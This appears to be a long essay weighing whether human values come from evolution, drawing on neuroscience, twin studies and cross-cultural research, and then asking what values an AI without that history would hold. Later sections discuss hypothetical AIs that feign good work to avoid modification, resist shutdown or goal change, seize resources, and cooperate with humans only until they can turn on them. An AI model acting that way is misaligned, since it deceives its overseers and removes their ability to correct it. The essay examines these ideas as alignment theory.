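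He compares this to building an AI that values trees. We might want its utility function to count the trees in its model of the world. But before we train the AI, we don't know which parts of its network will represent trees, so we can't write the code that counts them.

If Turner is right, genes also can't directly reward or punish thoughts about power, infidelity, high-status people or being cheated. They can link rewards to what the senses detect, because retinal cells are in predictable places. A circuit connected to those cells could recognise a cute face and trigger a reward without any learned concept.

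Turner objects to the suggestion that every brain comes to store the concept of a person in the same position relative to simpler concepts, such as shapes, because people born blind develop a very different layout. A circuit that identified the concept by its usual position would miss it in them, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that this reasoning would rule out the evolution of spines and hearts. Genes have no access to a finished spine either, and natural selection only has to keep the variants that work. Pope answered that he and Turner were describing a limit on the available mechanisms, much as chemistry limits how a cell can work. Pope is right that the cases differ, because a spine works regardless of what its owner learns, while a fear of death depends on a concept that a child may acquire at age four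 or seven. But Miller is right that natural selection could find an indirect route if one exists.

Turner lowered his estimate of the chance that genes have access to several such mental events from 8% to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman replied that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's argument is a good reason to ask how an instinct develops, but it gives little reason to think that evolution matters less, since chicks of the same species reliably go through the same development.

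Death may also be a poor example. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience researcher, doubts that humans have an innate fear of death. Anyone who wants to see their children grow up has a reason to stay alive, so people could learn to avoid death without an innate fear of it.

### From simple signals to learned concepts

One way round Turner's problem would be for genes to store examples. Genes might encode a few rough patterns that resemble trees, and the developed brain could then search for the neurons that respond most strongly to those patterns. The genes wouldn't need to specify in advance where those neurons are.

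Cannell proposes a similar idea, called correlation-guided proxy matching, as a generalisation of imprinting. Suppose a duckling has an innate detector for large moving things that quack. During its first day, the detector's activity correlates at 0.9 with the duckling's learned concept of its mother, 0.4 with that of its siblings and 0.1 with that of reeds. The brain links the urge to follow to the concept with the highest correlation, "mother". The duckling can now recognise her when she is silent and still, which the detector could not do. But if the first large moving thing it meets is a person, it may follow the person, as Lorenz's goslings did.

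Cannell hopes that the same mechanism explains sexual attraction and, with more steps, empathy. The innate starting points could be weak. *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026) discusses animals that move on their own within hours of birth or hatching. It contrasts rigid instincts with early predispositions that experience can easily change.

Byrnes develops a broader proposal in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he hypothesises that the learning part, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, produces nothing useful until it has had some experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and drives, and sends the learning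 part rewards and other training signals. A squirrel and a human have similar learning parts, but a squirrel's steering part rewards burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining status.

Each part has its own system for processing sensory input. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a diving bird. According to Byrnes, this reaction can't rely on the visual cortex, since genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will learn to recognise such shapes. A separate, innate visual system in the brainstem detects them instead.

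Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how Byrnes connects innate drives with learned concepts. He suggests that the learning part contains hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that each learns to predict one of the steering part's signals. Suppose a dog bites a boy, and the steering part makes his heart race. One circuit receives input from many of the boy's concepts and learns to predict the racing heart. Its connection from "dog" gets stronger because that concept was active just before the bite. "Tuesday" was active too, but its connection fades because most Tuesdays pass without a bite. Later, the boy's heart races when he hears that the neighbours have bought a dog, even though the steering part itself contains no concept of a dog.

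If this is right, someone can feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist she admires without having an innate concept of a scientist. But learning doesn't make the shame independent of evolution, because the circuit would have nothing to predict if the steering part had no signal for shame.

These theories disagree about how much detail people inherit.

| Hypothesis | What people inherit | Why someone wants her colleagues' respect | If our ancestors had evolved differently |
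|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved modularity | Many specialised programs | A program for status treats colleagues as rivals and allies | Different values, even in detail |
| A learner with many innate drives | A general learner and a complicated steering part | Learning connects a drive for status with "colleague" | Similar learning, different drives |
| A learner with a few crude rewards | A general learner and simple rewards, such as for smiles | Pleasing people led to rewards when she was young | Different rewards, with upbringing deciding more |

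The last row is close to shard theory. Byrnes thinks "crude" is the wrong word for the innate part. He guesses that describing our innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code, but listing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

Recent maps of the mouse brain fit his division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) reviews atlases that sort the brain's neurons by which genes are active in them. The cortex and other learning areas repeat a fairly small set of cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells in these deeper regions can cause thirst, itching or nausea. Doctors have produced despair, shame and extreme generosity in patients by stimulating such regions.

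The atlases are independent evidence, but the review's interpretation of them isn't, because it takes the two-part division from Byrnes and acknowledges his help. Many of these specialised cells also control breathing or swallowing, so we can't infer the number of innate values from their variety. Earlier experiments on infant rats may be more informative, because rats without a cortex still appear to suckle normally. At least that drive, then, doesn't depend on anything the cortex has learned.

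Some neuroscientists think that Byrnes and Cannell attribute too much to learning. The Transmitter's *Reverse engineering neural circuits* argues that evolution has probably hard-wired more of the brain than most people believe, because brain circuits contain very specialised cells that connect in regular patterns. Even flexible, learned behaviour may rely on some innate structure. If so, evolution could shape values in more detail than Byrnes's theory requires.

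### What twins can and can't tell us

Miller's main argument against shard theory came from behaviour genetics, which compares relatives to find out why people differ. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, we can estimate a trait's heritability by subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and doubling the result.

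In 2005 John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this method to thousands of American twins who had given their views on 28 topics, such as school prayer and the death penalty. Scores for overall conservatism had a correlation of about 0.65 between identical twins and 0.43 between fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of

2 × (0.65 − 0.43) = 0.44.

The heritability of party identification was only 0.14, while the environment that twins shared accounted for 0.41 of the variation. Genes seem to affect whether someone leans towards tradition more than whether they identify as a Republican.

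Other studies also show that genes matter. In 2014 Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and put the heritability of political ideology at about 40%. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, including benevolence, power and tradition. In 2008 Julie Schermer and colleagues gave several hundred adult twins a questionnaire about these values and found heritabilities of roughly 10% to 40%. Miller also cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 human traits of all kinds, which found an average heritability of 49%.

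These estimates are too high if parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. They can be too low if people marry partners who share their politics, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genes.

The heritability of traits often rises as children grow up. One review Miller cites puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Miller argued that shard theory implies heritability should fall as children gain experience, because the theory gives genes little influence after they set up the reward system before birth. Pope replied that a reward system keeps influencing people throughout their lives. He had expected genes to explain about half of the differences between people in a typical trait anyway.

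Byrnes gave an example of how heritability could rise with age. Suppose a girl has innate drives that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she grows up without hearing any, so she doesn't hold such views as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, comes across the ideas, and likes them. This fits a 2009 study by Hatemi and colleagues, which found little genetic influence on the political attitudes of children and teenagers, but a substantial influence among people in their early twenties who had left home.

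The heritability of values is evidence that genes affect them, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. It doesn't show whether genes build a module for conservatism or merely make some people more easily frightened, which then affects what they learn.

More importantly, heritability is about differences between people, and Taylor's assumption is mostly about what people have in common. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, but most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is close to zero. If natural selection had given everyone the same love of their children, the heritability of that love would be zero too.

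Heritability can also be high when genes have only an indirect effect. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that when only women wore earrings in America, wearing them was highly heritable, because people who wore them and people who didn't had different chromosomes. The genetic difference affected behaviour through a custom, not through a gene that made people want earrings.

A twin study within one culture also cannot detect effects that the culture has on everyone in it. Imagine that support for arranged marriage ranges from 10 to 30 points in one country and from 70 to 90 in another, and that genes explain all the differences within each country. Twin researchers in either country would report a heritability of 100%. Yet a child who moved from the first country to the second as a baby might end up with a score 60 points higher than if they had stayed.

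Selective breeding is a more direct test of whether a different evolutionary history leads to different wants. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes, choosing only the tamest as parents. His team limited the cubs' contact with humans so that training couldn't explain the results. By the tenth generation, 18% of the cubs were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking their keepers, and by the twentieth, 35% were. Pope mentions these foxes as a sign that inherited reward systems vary. They also show that selection can change what an animal wants from others within a few decades, but they don't show that it can produce something as abstract as a sense of justice.

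### Shared values and different customs

If evolution gave all humans similar drives, we should find similar values in very different societies. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how schoolteachers in 56 countries, students in 54 and broader samples of people in 13 ranked the ten basic values. Benevolence, self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.8 or higher with the average ranking across countries.

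The values people say they hold are strikingly similar across countries, but this doesn't show that people want the same things, because people everywhere may have learned that benevolence sounds better than ambition.

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies instead, in a study they published in 2019. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

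- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property.

In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody.

The result is less informative about how societies settle conflicts between these values. Two peoples may both praise helping one's group, but one does it by sharing fish and the other by raiding its neighbours. A universal value also need not be innate. People everywhere cook, probably because cooking is useful and easy to learn from others rather than because they have an instinct for it. Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking partly by what any society needs to function.

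In a computer simulation, learners developed a social preference without an innate rule for it. Researchers put artificial neural networks into virtual fish bodies and raised them in virtual tanks. Networks that learned from rewards and from curiosity came to prefer the company of their own group, as real fish do. Real fish may not learn the preference in the same way, but a preference shared by a whole species isn't necessarily specified by its genes.

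Societies also differ widely. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Purely selfish players would offer almost nothing and accept anything. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

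People in every society behaved as if they cared about more than money, but they differed in what they considered fair. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where they gained more from working together, as whalers do. The Machiguenga rejected almost no offers, even low ones, while some groups in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues suggest that this is because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. So people may share a concern with fairness or reputation but learn from their neighbours what it requires.

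A commenter in the debate about human values contrasted the Jains with the Mongols. Some Jain monks sweep the ground in front of them to avoid treading on insects, whereas Genghis Khan's armies massacred the populations of entire cities. Genes can't explain much of this contrast, because modern Mongolians inherited most of their genes from medieval Mongols but don't carry out such massacres.

Sarma and Hay suggest that apparent conflicts between cultures may conceal values that people share. They give the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food and the other for Italian, but the first wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. Similarly, a Jain monk and a Mongol warrior may both have wanted the respect of their companions and to do what their leaders considered right. This probably explains part of the difference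 between them, but not all of it, because a monk who sincerely cares about insects wouldn't start killing them if his companions began to admire it.

### People who don't mind pain

Taylor's preferred example of a basic value is avoiding pain, because people with pain asymbolia feel pain without minding it. They usually have brain damage, often to the insula, an area of cortex deep in each side of the brain. They can say where a pin has pricked them and that it feels sharp, but they may smile instead of pulling away.

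The condition doesn't show that the wish for pain to stop is innate, because brain damage can also take away learned abilities, such as reading. Newborn babies are better evidence. They cry and pull their feet away when a nurse pricks their heels for a blood test, long before they could have learned that injuries are dangerous.

On a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Ann Kennedy described a woman with a genetic mutation who feels no pain and says she has never felt angry or afraid. Kennedy thinks the mutation may prevent the woman's hypothalamus from sustaining the activity behind lasting motivational states. That would fit the idea that the hypothalamus supplies basic drives, but Kennedy offers it only as a possibility, and it relies on one woman's description of her own feelings.

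Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who understand other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If they had an ordinary upbringing, they are evidence against the idea that any capable learner would acquire sympathy from living among people. But this argument requires knowing that the cause was genetic, and some people with similar traits were badly treated as children.

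### Which values would have been different?

Strong evidence links evolution to our most basic wants, such as avoiding pain, eating, drinking, keeping warm, having sex, caring for our young and having company. Many appear in newborns or other mammals, and researchers can trigger some in rodents by activating particular cells. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has traced a mouse's urge to seek company after isolation to circuits in its hypothalamus. Natural selection would not have favoured such circuits in creatures that never needed food, parents or companions.

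Sympathy, fairness, loyalty and the desire for status probably depend on evolution too, but more loosely. They appear in some form in every well-studied society, and differences between people in these values are partly genetic. Our ancestors' way of life probably gave us drives that make these values easy to learn. But culture influences who people think deserves sympathy and what they count as a fair share, and some of the similarity between societies may come from problems that all groups face rather than from genes.

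There is no evidence that evolution determines the details of more specific commitments, such as supporting a political party, refusing to eat pork or opposing slavery. Whole societies have changed their views on such matters within a few generations, which is too fast for natural selection to explain. These commitments still depend on evolution indirectly, because a religion or political movement has to appeal to people who already care about their families, their reputations and not being hurt.

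It is harder to tell whether curiosity and the wish to stay alive depend on evolutionary history. People may have innate drives towards both, but both are useful for almost any other goal, so a learner with quite different drives might also acquire them. Byrnes suspects that any general intelligence needs some innate curiosity early on, before it has learned that information is useful. If he is right, any process that produced minds as capable as ours would have had to give them some innate curiosity, as evolution did.

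## What would an AI with no evolutionary past come to value?

Even if human values depend on evolution, it doesn't follow that an unaligned AI would lack them. Pocket calculators do the same arithmetic as we do, although they didn't evolve. Taylor's inference also requires that nothing in the making of the AI has the same effects as our evolutionary history, and that no other process leads to the same values.

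Whether our values depend on evolution is a separate question from whether an AI would share them, and either answer to the first is consistent with either answer to the second.

| | An AI that nobody tried to align shares our values | It has other values |
|---|---|---|
| **Our values depend on evolution** | Engineers scan a human brain and run it as a program, which inherits the person's values | Evolution gave us sympathy, and nothing in the AI's training produces it |
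| **Our values don't depend on evolution** | Every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers the same moral truths and acts on them | Children learn their values from their families, and the AI grows up in a data centre |

Taylor expects the combination at the top right. She could be right about evolution and still be wrong about a particular AI, as the brain scan shows. The data centre shows that someone can accept her conclusion about AI while rejecting her assumption about evolution.

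### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to see for itself what is worth wanting, though many people hope it will. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. An AI could have a great deal of that skill and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

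Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also considers a man invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. On a Wednesday, the man would rather face agony next Tuesday than a mild headache next Monday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there may be moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but an AI might plan brilliantly without being able to understand them.

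In his Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal that can be pursued, there could be a highly intelligent mind that pursues it. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be any more complicated or defective than one with a nicer goal. The strong form would be false if, for example, an AI could keep wanting paperclips only by being unable to understand how pointless they are.

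In his main argument, aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would remember to eat, and would do research if it led to better factories. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason exactly the same way without being paid. The argument doesn't cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because no payment would help us achieve those.

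Arbital also appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and any one that wants paperclips would disprove the claim that none does. In Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a critic answers that there are infinitely many whole numbers too, yet none has two different prime factorisations. An undiscovered theorem might similarly rule out some combinations of intelligence and goals. This is a good reply to the argument from numbers, but it doesn't affect the aliens example, which describes how the paperclip-maker would think.

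Taylor objects for a different reason, which is that the aliens change our beliefs about paperclips, not our values, and clever people revise their beliefs. As we learned more, we might change our minds about which aliens keep their promises or what they count as a paperclip. So the example shows that a clever mind can pursue paperclips, but not that its goal would stay the same as it became cleverer.

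Yudkowsky argues that an AI would try to keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill them. In the same way, an AI that wants paperclips would refuse to stop wanting them, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. The argument assumes that the AI can tell which changes would alter its goal.

Even the strong form of the thesis doesn't show how likely any goal is, just as a die that can land on any face isn't necessarily fair. People often miss this distinction. A critic in the effective altruism movement ran a small poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. When he worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible in theory. Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend only the second reading, which can't establish that an unaligned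 AI would probably lack human values.

### What training selects

How likely a goal is depends on how developers make the AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, suggests we should expect an AI to have whatever motivations lead it to behave in ways that get those motivations selected.

Suppose developers train three AIs to write software. The first wants its users to have working programs. The second wants a high score. The third wants paperclips, but writes good software because it expects the developers to change it otherwise. If all three write the same code, they get the same score, so the developers can't use the score to choose between them.

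Training probably favours some of the goals that fit over others. Taylor points out that the usual training method makes many small changes to a network, each of which brings it closer to solving the problem. The AI that wants paperclips has to work out that good software will protect its long-term plans, while the one that wants working programs can skip this step. Training might therefore first find a simple wish to do the task. That wish would still differ from human values, because an AI could care about working programs and be indifferent to whether anybody is alive to use them.

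People can also select among finished AIs. In the discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive*, a commenter suggests that if AI improves slowly and the AIs are not deceptive, people could create evolutionary pressure towards friendliness by deleting any system that tries to do harm. If some AIs are deceptive, deletion also favours the ones that hide their aims best.

### Is kindness more like blood or like a joint?

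Yudkowsky and Soares argue most directly that an AI would not arrive at our values by accident. They suggest that human sympathy began as a side effect of using one's own brain to predict other people's. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they extend this to other values, tracing friendship to our ancestors' need for allies within the tribe and romantic love to the way they mated. They think these feelings blurred together with love of family into a general goodwill in humans, because evolution took shortcuts when our ancestors were not clever enough to work out whom to help.

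Social feelings could have evolved differently in an alien species that was good at arithmetic before it began to live in large groups. Its members might feel a precise loyalty to anyone who shares half their genes, a quarter as much to anyone who shares an eighth, and none to anyone else. They could still form alliances with strangers by explicit agreement, without feeling friendly towards them.

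Humour is a similar case. A person can guess what her friends will find funny by asking whether she finds it funny herself, but an AI can learn what amuses people without being amused.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's mind to a robot arm. Our arms need soft skin and blood because of what is easy for evolution to build. A robot arm runs on electricity and needs neither, though someone who had seen only living arms might expect every arm to need both.

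We can also use the comparison against Yudkowsky and Soares. A robot arm has no blood, but it has joints, because it has to bend to reach round corners. So we have to ask whether each human value is like blood, which a different design can do without, or like a joint, which any design that does the same job needs. A mind could probably do without laughter. Curiosity looks more like a joint, since any mind that has to learn needs some way of seeking out information, although they doubt that it has to take its human form. Kindness is harder to classify. If it is only one of several ways to get the benefits of cooperation, an AI could use another.

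### Shared means and rival ends

Some goals are useful to almost any agent. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the basic idea. Suppose one AI wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible and another wants to count sand. Both have reasons to

- keep running, since neither can finish its work after someone switches it off
- keep their present goals, since an AI that stops caring about π will stop calculating it
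- become more intelligent and improve their technology
- acquire energy, materials and computers.

Modest goals don't necessarily prevent this. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check whether it had miscounted, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do and using resources has no downside for it, it has no reason to stop.

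An AI can want to survive and have plenty of resources, as people do, without sharing our values, because it may want them for different ends. The AI that calculates π needs the same electricity as a hospital, but the world it would most prefer, in which computers cover the Earth, is as bad for us as the world that the AI that counts sand would most prefer.

The resemblance is also weaker than it looks, because most people value staying alive for its own sake. An AI that wants to live only to calculate π would let someone delete it if a faster copy took over the work.

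### Could intelligence become its own goal?

The British philosopher Nick Land draws the opposite conclusion from the same list of drives. He thinks self-preservation, acquiring resources and above all increasing intelligence are the only final goals that matter. He argues that every final value nature has produced is an exaggeration of something that began as a means, and that an AI that improves its own intelligence will beat any rival that restrains itself for the sake of another goal.

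Land also changes the story about Gandhi. He imagines a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that refusing it means trusting something other than intelligence to work out what is right, which he considers self-defeating. A commenter replied that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or think first about which changes to his values he would welcome.

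*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) turns Land's view into an argument about competition. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an AI kind, but argues that the paperclip-maker's goal would put it at a disadvantage. The AI would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training. It would also have to compete with AIs that put everything into becoming more capable.

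A small handicap can add up. Suppose two AIs could each double their resources every year, but one of them first spends 1% on paperclips. After a century it has

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

as much as its rival, and after a thousand years about one part in 23,000.

The standard reply is that a clever paperclip-maker would devote no resources to paperclips until it had defeated its rivals, so it would grow as fast as they do. According to the post, an AI can pursue intelligence as a means, but its original goal probably wouldn't survive all the changes along the way. The goal might be lost, but storing it takes few resources, and the AI could put off many of the hard questions about paperclips until it was ready to make some.

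The post also cites human history, in which our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of the early universe, and their desire for status has led to rockets and abstract mathematics. This shows that old drives can lead to new pursuits as intelligence grows, but not that they turn into a desire for intelligence itself, since astronomers still enjoy food and love their children.

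Competition may not favour the most intelligent. Ants do very well with tiny brains. One commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so competition should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. In the worst case, simple machines that only spread through space and copy themselves might crowd out everything else. Taylor answered that humans use more energy than ants but can do things ants can't, and that the winning side in a conflict in space would probably combine clever and simple parts. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that selection favours enough intelligence for the task rather than as much as possible.

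Selection also needs competitors, so an AI that gained control of everything might keep a foolish goal forever. The post calls this the real crux, but argues that staying in control would still take a lot of intelligence, because the AI would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But intelligence is then again a means to something else.

Even if Land is right, Taylor's conclusion still holds, because the AIs would converge with one another and not with us. The post suggests that a universe full of growing understanding could be valuable without people in it. Some people may agree, but by Taylor's definition the value of such a universe depends on what humans want, and nearly all humans want to stay alive.

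### Taylor's oblique alternative

In a later essay, Taylor argues that values are oblique to intelligence, which means that agents' values change as they become more intelligent but don't all become the same. She rejects both the orthogonal view, in which an agent could become more intelligent without any change in what it wants, and Land's "diagonal" view, in which all agents would want the same thing once they were intelligent enough.

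One of her reasons is that limited minds can't maximise expected utility exactly. Their preferences are partly inconsistent, and she expects this inconsistency to shrink as the minds improve. She illustrates this with logical induction, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a betting market where programs trade and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so bets on them are never settled. Suppose the market starts by giving such a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. The two should add up to 1, so trading will eventually correct them, but they could end at 0.7 and 0.3, at 0.4 and 0.6, or somewhere else. If the statements were about how good various outcomes are, more thinking would change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

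The example shows how values could be oblique, but an engineer might still write a fixed utility function and use the market only for beliefs. Taylor replies that some of the beliefs would remain open even then and could affect what the AI does. Her argument also concerns the form of values more than their content, since an AI can value paperclips as consistently as it can value human flourishing. There may also be little pressure to become fully consistent. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them.

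Taylor has a stronger argument about concepts. We express what we want in terms of what we think exists, and intelligent agents change their minds about what exists. Suppose someone wants to sleep in the room next to the kitchen, and then gets a better plan of the house. If the new plan only adds the position of the windows, the wish doesn't change. If it shows a corridor all round the kitchen, no room is next to the kitchen. They may have wanted to be near the food or to be warmed by the stove, and they now have to decide which matters. Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory general rule for such decisions.

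Some discoveries change a person's values more than others. Parents didn't stop loving their children when they learned that children are made of cells. But a man who most wants to please the god of the river may have nothing left to aim for when he stops believing in the god. Redefining "paperclip" in terms of atoms seems closer to the first case, at least until the AI can make paperclips too small to hold paper and has to decide whether they count.

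Taylor also argues that clever people notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit. For example, someone may think at first that she would not survive the replacement of all her atoms, then learn that two atoms of the same kind are interchangeable and conclude that it doesn't matter which ones she is made of. Taylor thinks such conclusions are more common among people who have thought hard about such questions. That may be so, but these people have often read the same books, and some took up the subject because they already found the conclusions attractive. Moreover, a symmetry affects what someone wants only if she already wants to treat similar cases alike, and an AI could see that Alice's pain is just like Bob's without caring about either.

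Taylor's guess is that values and intelligence are about 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, though she admits it isn't clear what question this number answers. If she is right, the picture in her earlier essay needs to change. A very intelligent AI and a very intelligent human might end up wanting nearly the same things, but those things could be far from what any human wants now. She now thinks it is impossible to give a superintelligence humans' existing values. A commenter replied that alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences can differ and only some would have values we could recognise as ours. Taylor answered that we would have less influence than people had hoped, because we could pass on only a translation of our values.

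### Would AIs have to learn to get along?

An AI might also come to humanlike values through society. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argues that "human values" can mean what individuals pursue for themselves, the rules that let them live together, or the tastes and customs of a culture. He thinks the rules, such as those against murder and theft, are easy to discover. Aliens with very different tastes could invent property, so an AI might arrive at it without much help.

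A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* makes a similar point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, calling cooperation a convergent value for agents who know nothing else. In this game, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. If the other player cooperates until someone cheats her and then cheats for ever, the expected totals are

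- always cooperating: 10 × 3 = 30
- always cheating: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

Two players with nothing in common except a wish for points can therefore do well by keeping the peace.

The result depends on whether the victim can retaliate. If she is too weak to do anything but keep cooperating, the cheat gets 5 in every round, or 50 in total, and has no reason to stop. Bostrom makes the same point about an AI that calculates π. It might help people for as long as that is the best way to get more digits, and turn on them as soon as it expects to get more without them.

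Many people would keep a promise to a friend who has died, even though the friend can no longer reward or punish them. Our ancestors may have learned to value loyalty because it benefited them, but we now value it even when it doesn't benefit us. An AI that keeps promises only because doing so benefits it follows the same rule without valuing loyalty.

An AI might deliberately come to value keeping its word. Bostrom notes that an agent can lose good deals if nobody trusts it, so it may choose to make keeping its word a final goal and let others inspect the change. This would protect us only if we could check the AI's goals and it wanted something from us at the time. Other AIs may be better able to check its goals and more likely to have something it wants. The AIs could then form a society with strict rules against theft and murder that apply only to its members.

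A commenter made a similar objection, pointing out that "do not murder" has never protected animals. Barnett answered that our relations with AIs would differ in many ways from our relations with animals, which can't speak. He expects AIs to learn from our data, work in our economy and inherit our legal system, in which humans already count as persons. He claims only that these laws are not an extremely narrow target, not that AIs will automatically obey them. This is a reasonable claim about rules, but it relies on AIs starting out inside human society, so it gives much less reason to expect humanlike rules from an AI that develops without us.

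### Humans, aliens and machines

Taylor ranks intelligent aliens and other animals further from human values than other humans, and an unaligned AI further still. She doesn't estimate the size of the gaps.

Aliens may be more likely than an AI to share human values because they would have evolved too. Bostrom would not be surprised if they cared about food, injury, disease and their young. If they lived in groups, they might also care about loyalty, reputation and members who take more than their share. An AI need not care about any of these. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is much more likely in aliens than in an AI trained on artificial problems and on predicting human text, though they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders.

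But having similar values doesn't guarantee a good score on Taylor's measure, because many of the values we would share with aliens are indexical. Aliens who love their children as we love ours might fill the Earth with their own children and leave no room for ours. Someone who cares about love and family wherever they occur would still prefer that to a planet covered in computers calculating π, but someone who mainly wants her own children to live would find the two almost equally bad. The ranking is therefore more convincing for our impartial values than for our selfish ones. It also assumes that an AI gets little from us in training, but training on human writing might give an AI values closer to ours than any alien's.

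Taylor expects capability and alignment to go together among minds very like our own. Our values helped our ancestors survive, so a change that removes one of them often makes a person less capable. For example, people who don't mind pain are more likely to injure themselves. She accepts that very different minds could be more capable than ours and share none of our values.

This gives her another reason to prefer enhancing humans to building a new kind of mind. Enhancement might change people's values somewhat, but she thinks the gain in ability could easily be worth it. The argument is stronger for repairing damage than for enhancement. Most random changes to a working brain make it worse in several ways at once, but engineers would select their changes. If they kept only those that raised scores on a reasoning test, they could produce a cleverer person who cared less about others, and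 the test would not detect the difference in values.

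## What do AI systems trained on human writing come to value?

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting what people wrote. If our values show in our writing, a model might pick them up without having a body or an evolutionary history like ours, and without any developer trying to align it.

### Heylighen's case for inherited values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that something like this has already happened. He begins by contrasting a river, which does nothing when it runs dry, with an animal, which looks for water when it is thirsty. Living things constantly rebuild their own parts, a process known as autopoiesis, and they die if it stops. Some things therefore help them and others harm them, and Heylighen thinks value comes from this difference.

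An animal that dies of poison can't learn to avoid it. Natural selection has instead given animals internal substitutes for itself, which Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Selectors that evolved later allow more foresight, so a person who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and walk round it. Heylighen stresses that nothing in the body adds up all these judgements into a single utility.

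Language models don't maintain themselves. If the power fails, a model stops running and does nothing to restore it. Users supply its goals and receive its answers, and developers keep the models that users find useful. Heylighen concludes that language models have no drive to survive, compete or dominate, and that their typical fault is flattery.

But he thinks AI systems trained on human writing do absorb human values from it. If we give a model the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong", because that is how people continue the sentence. Training on human feedback then strengthens this tendency.

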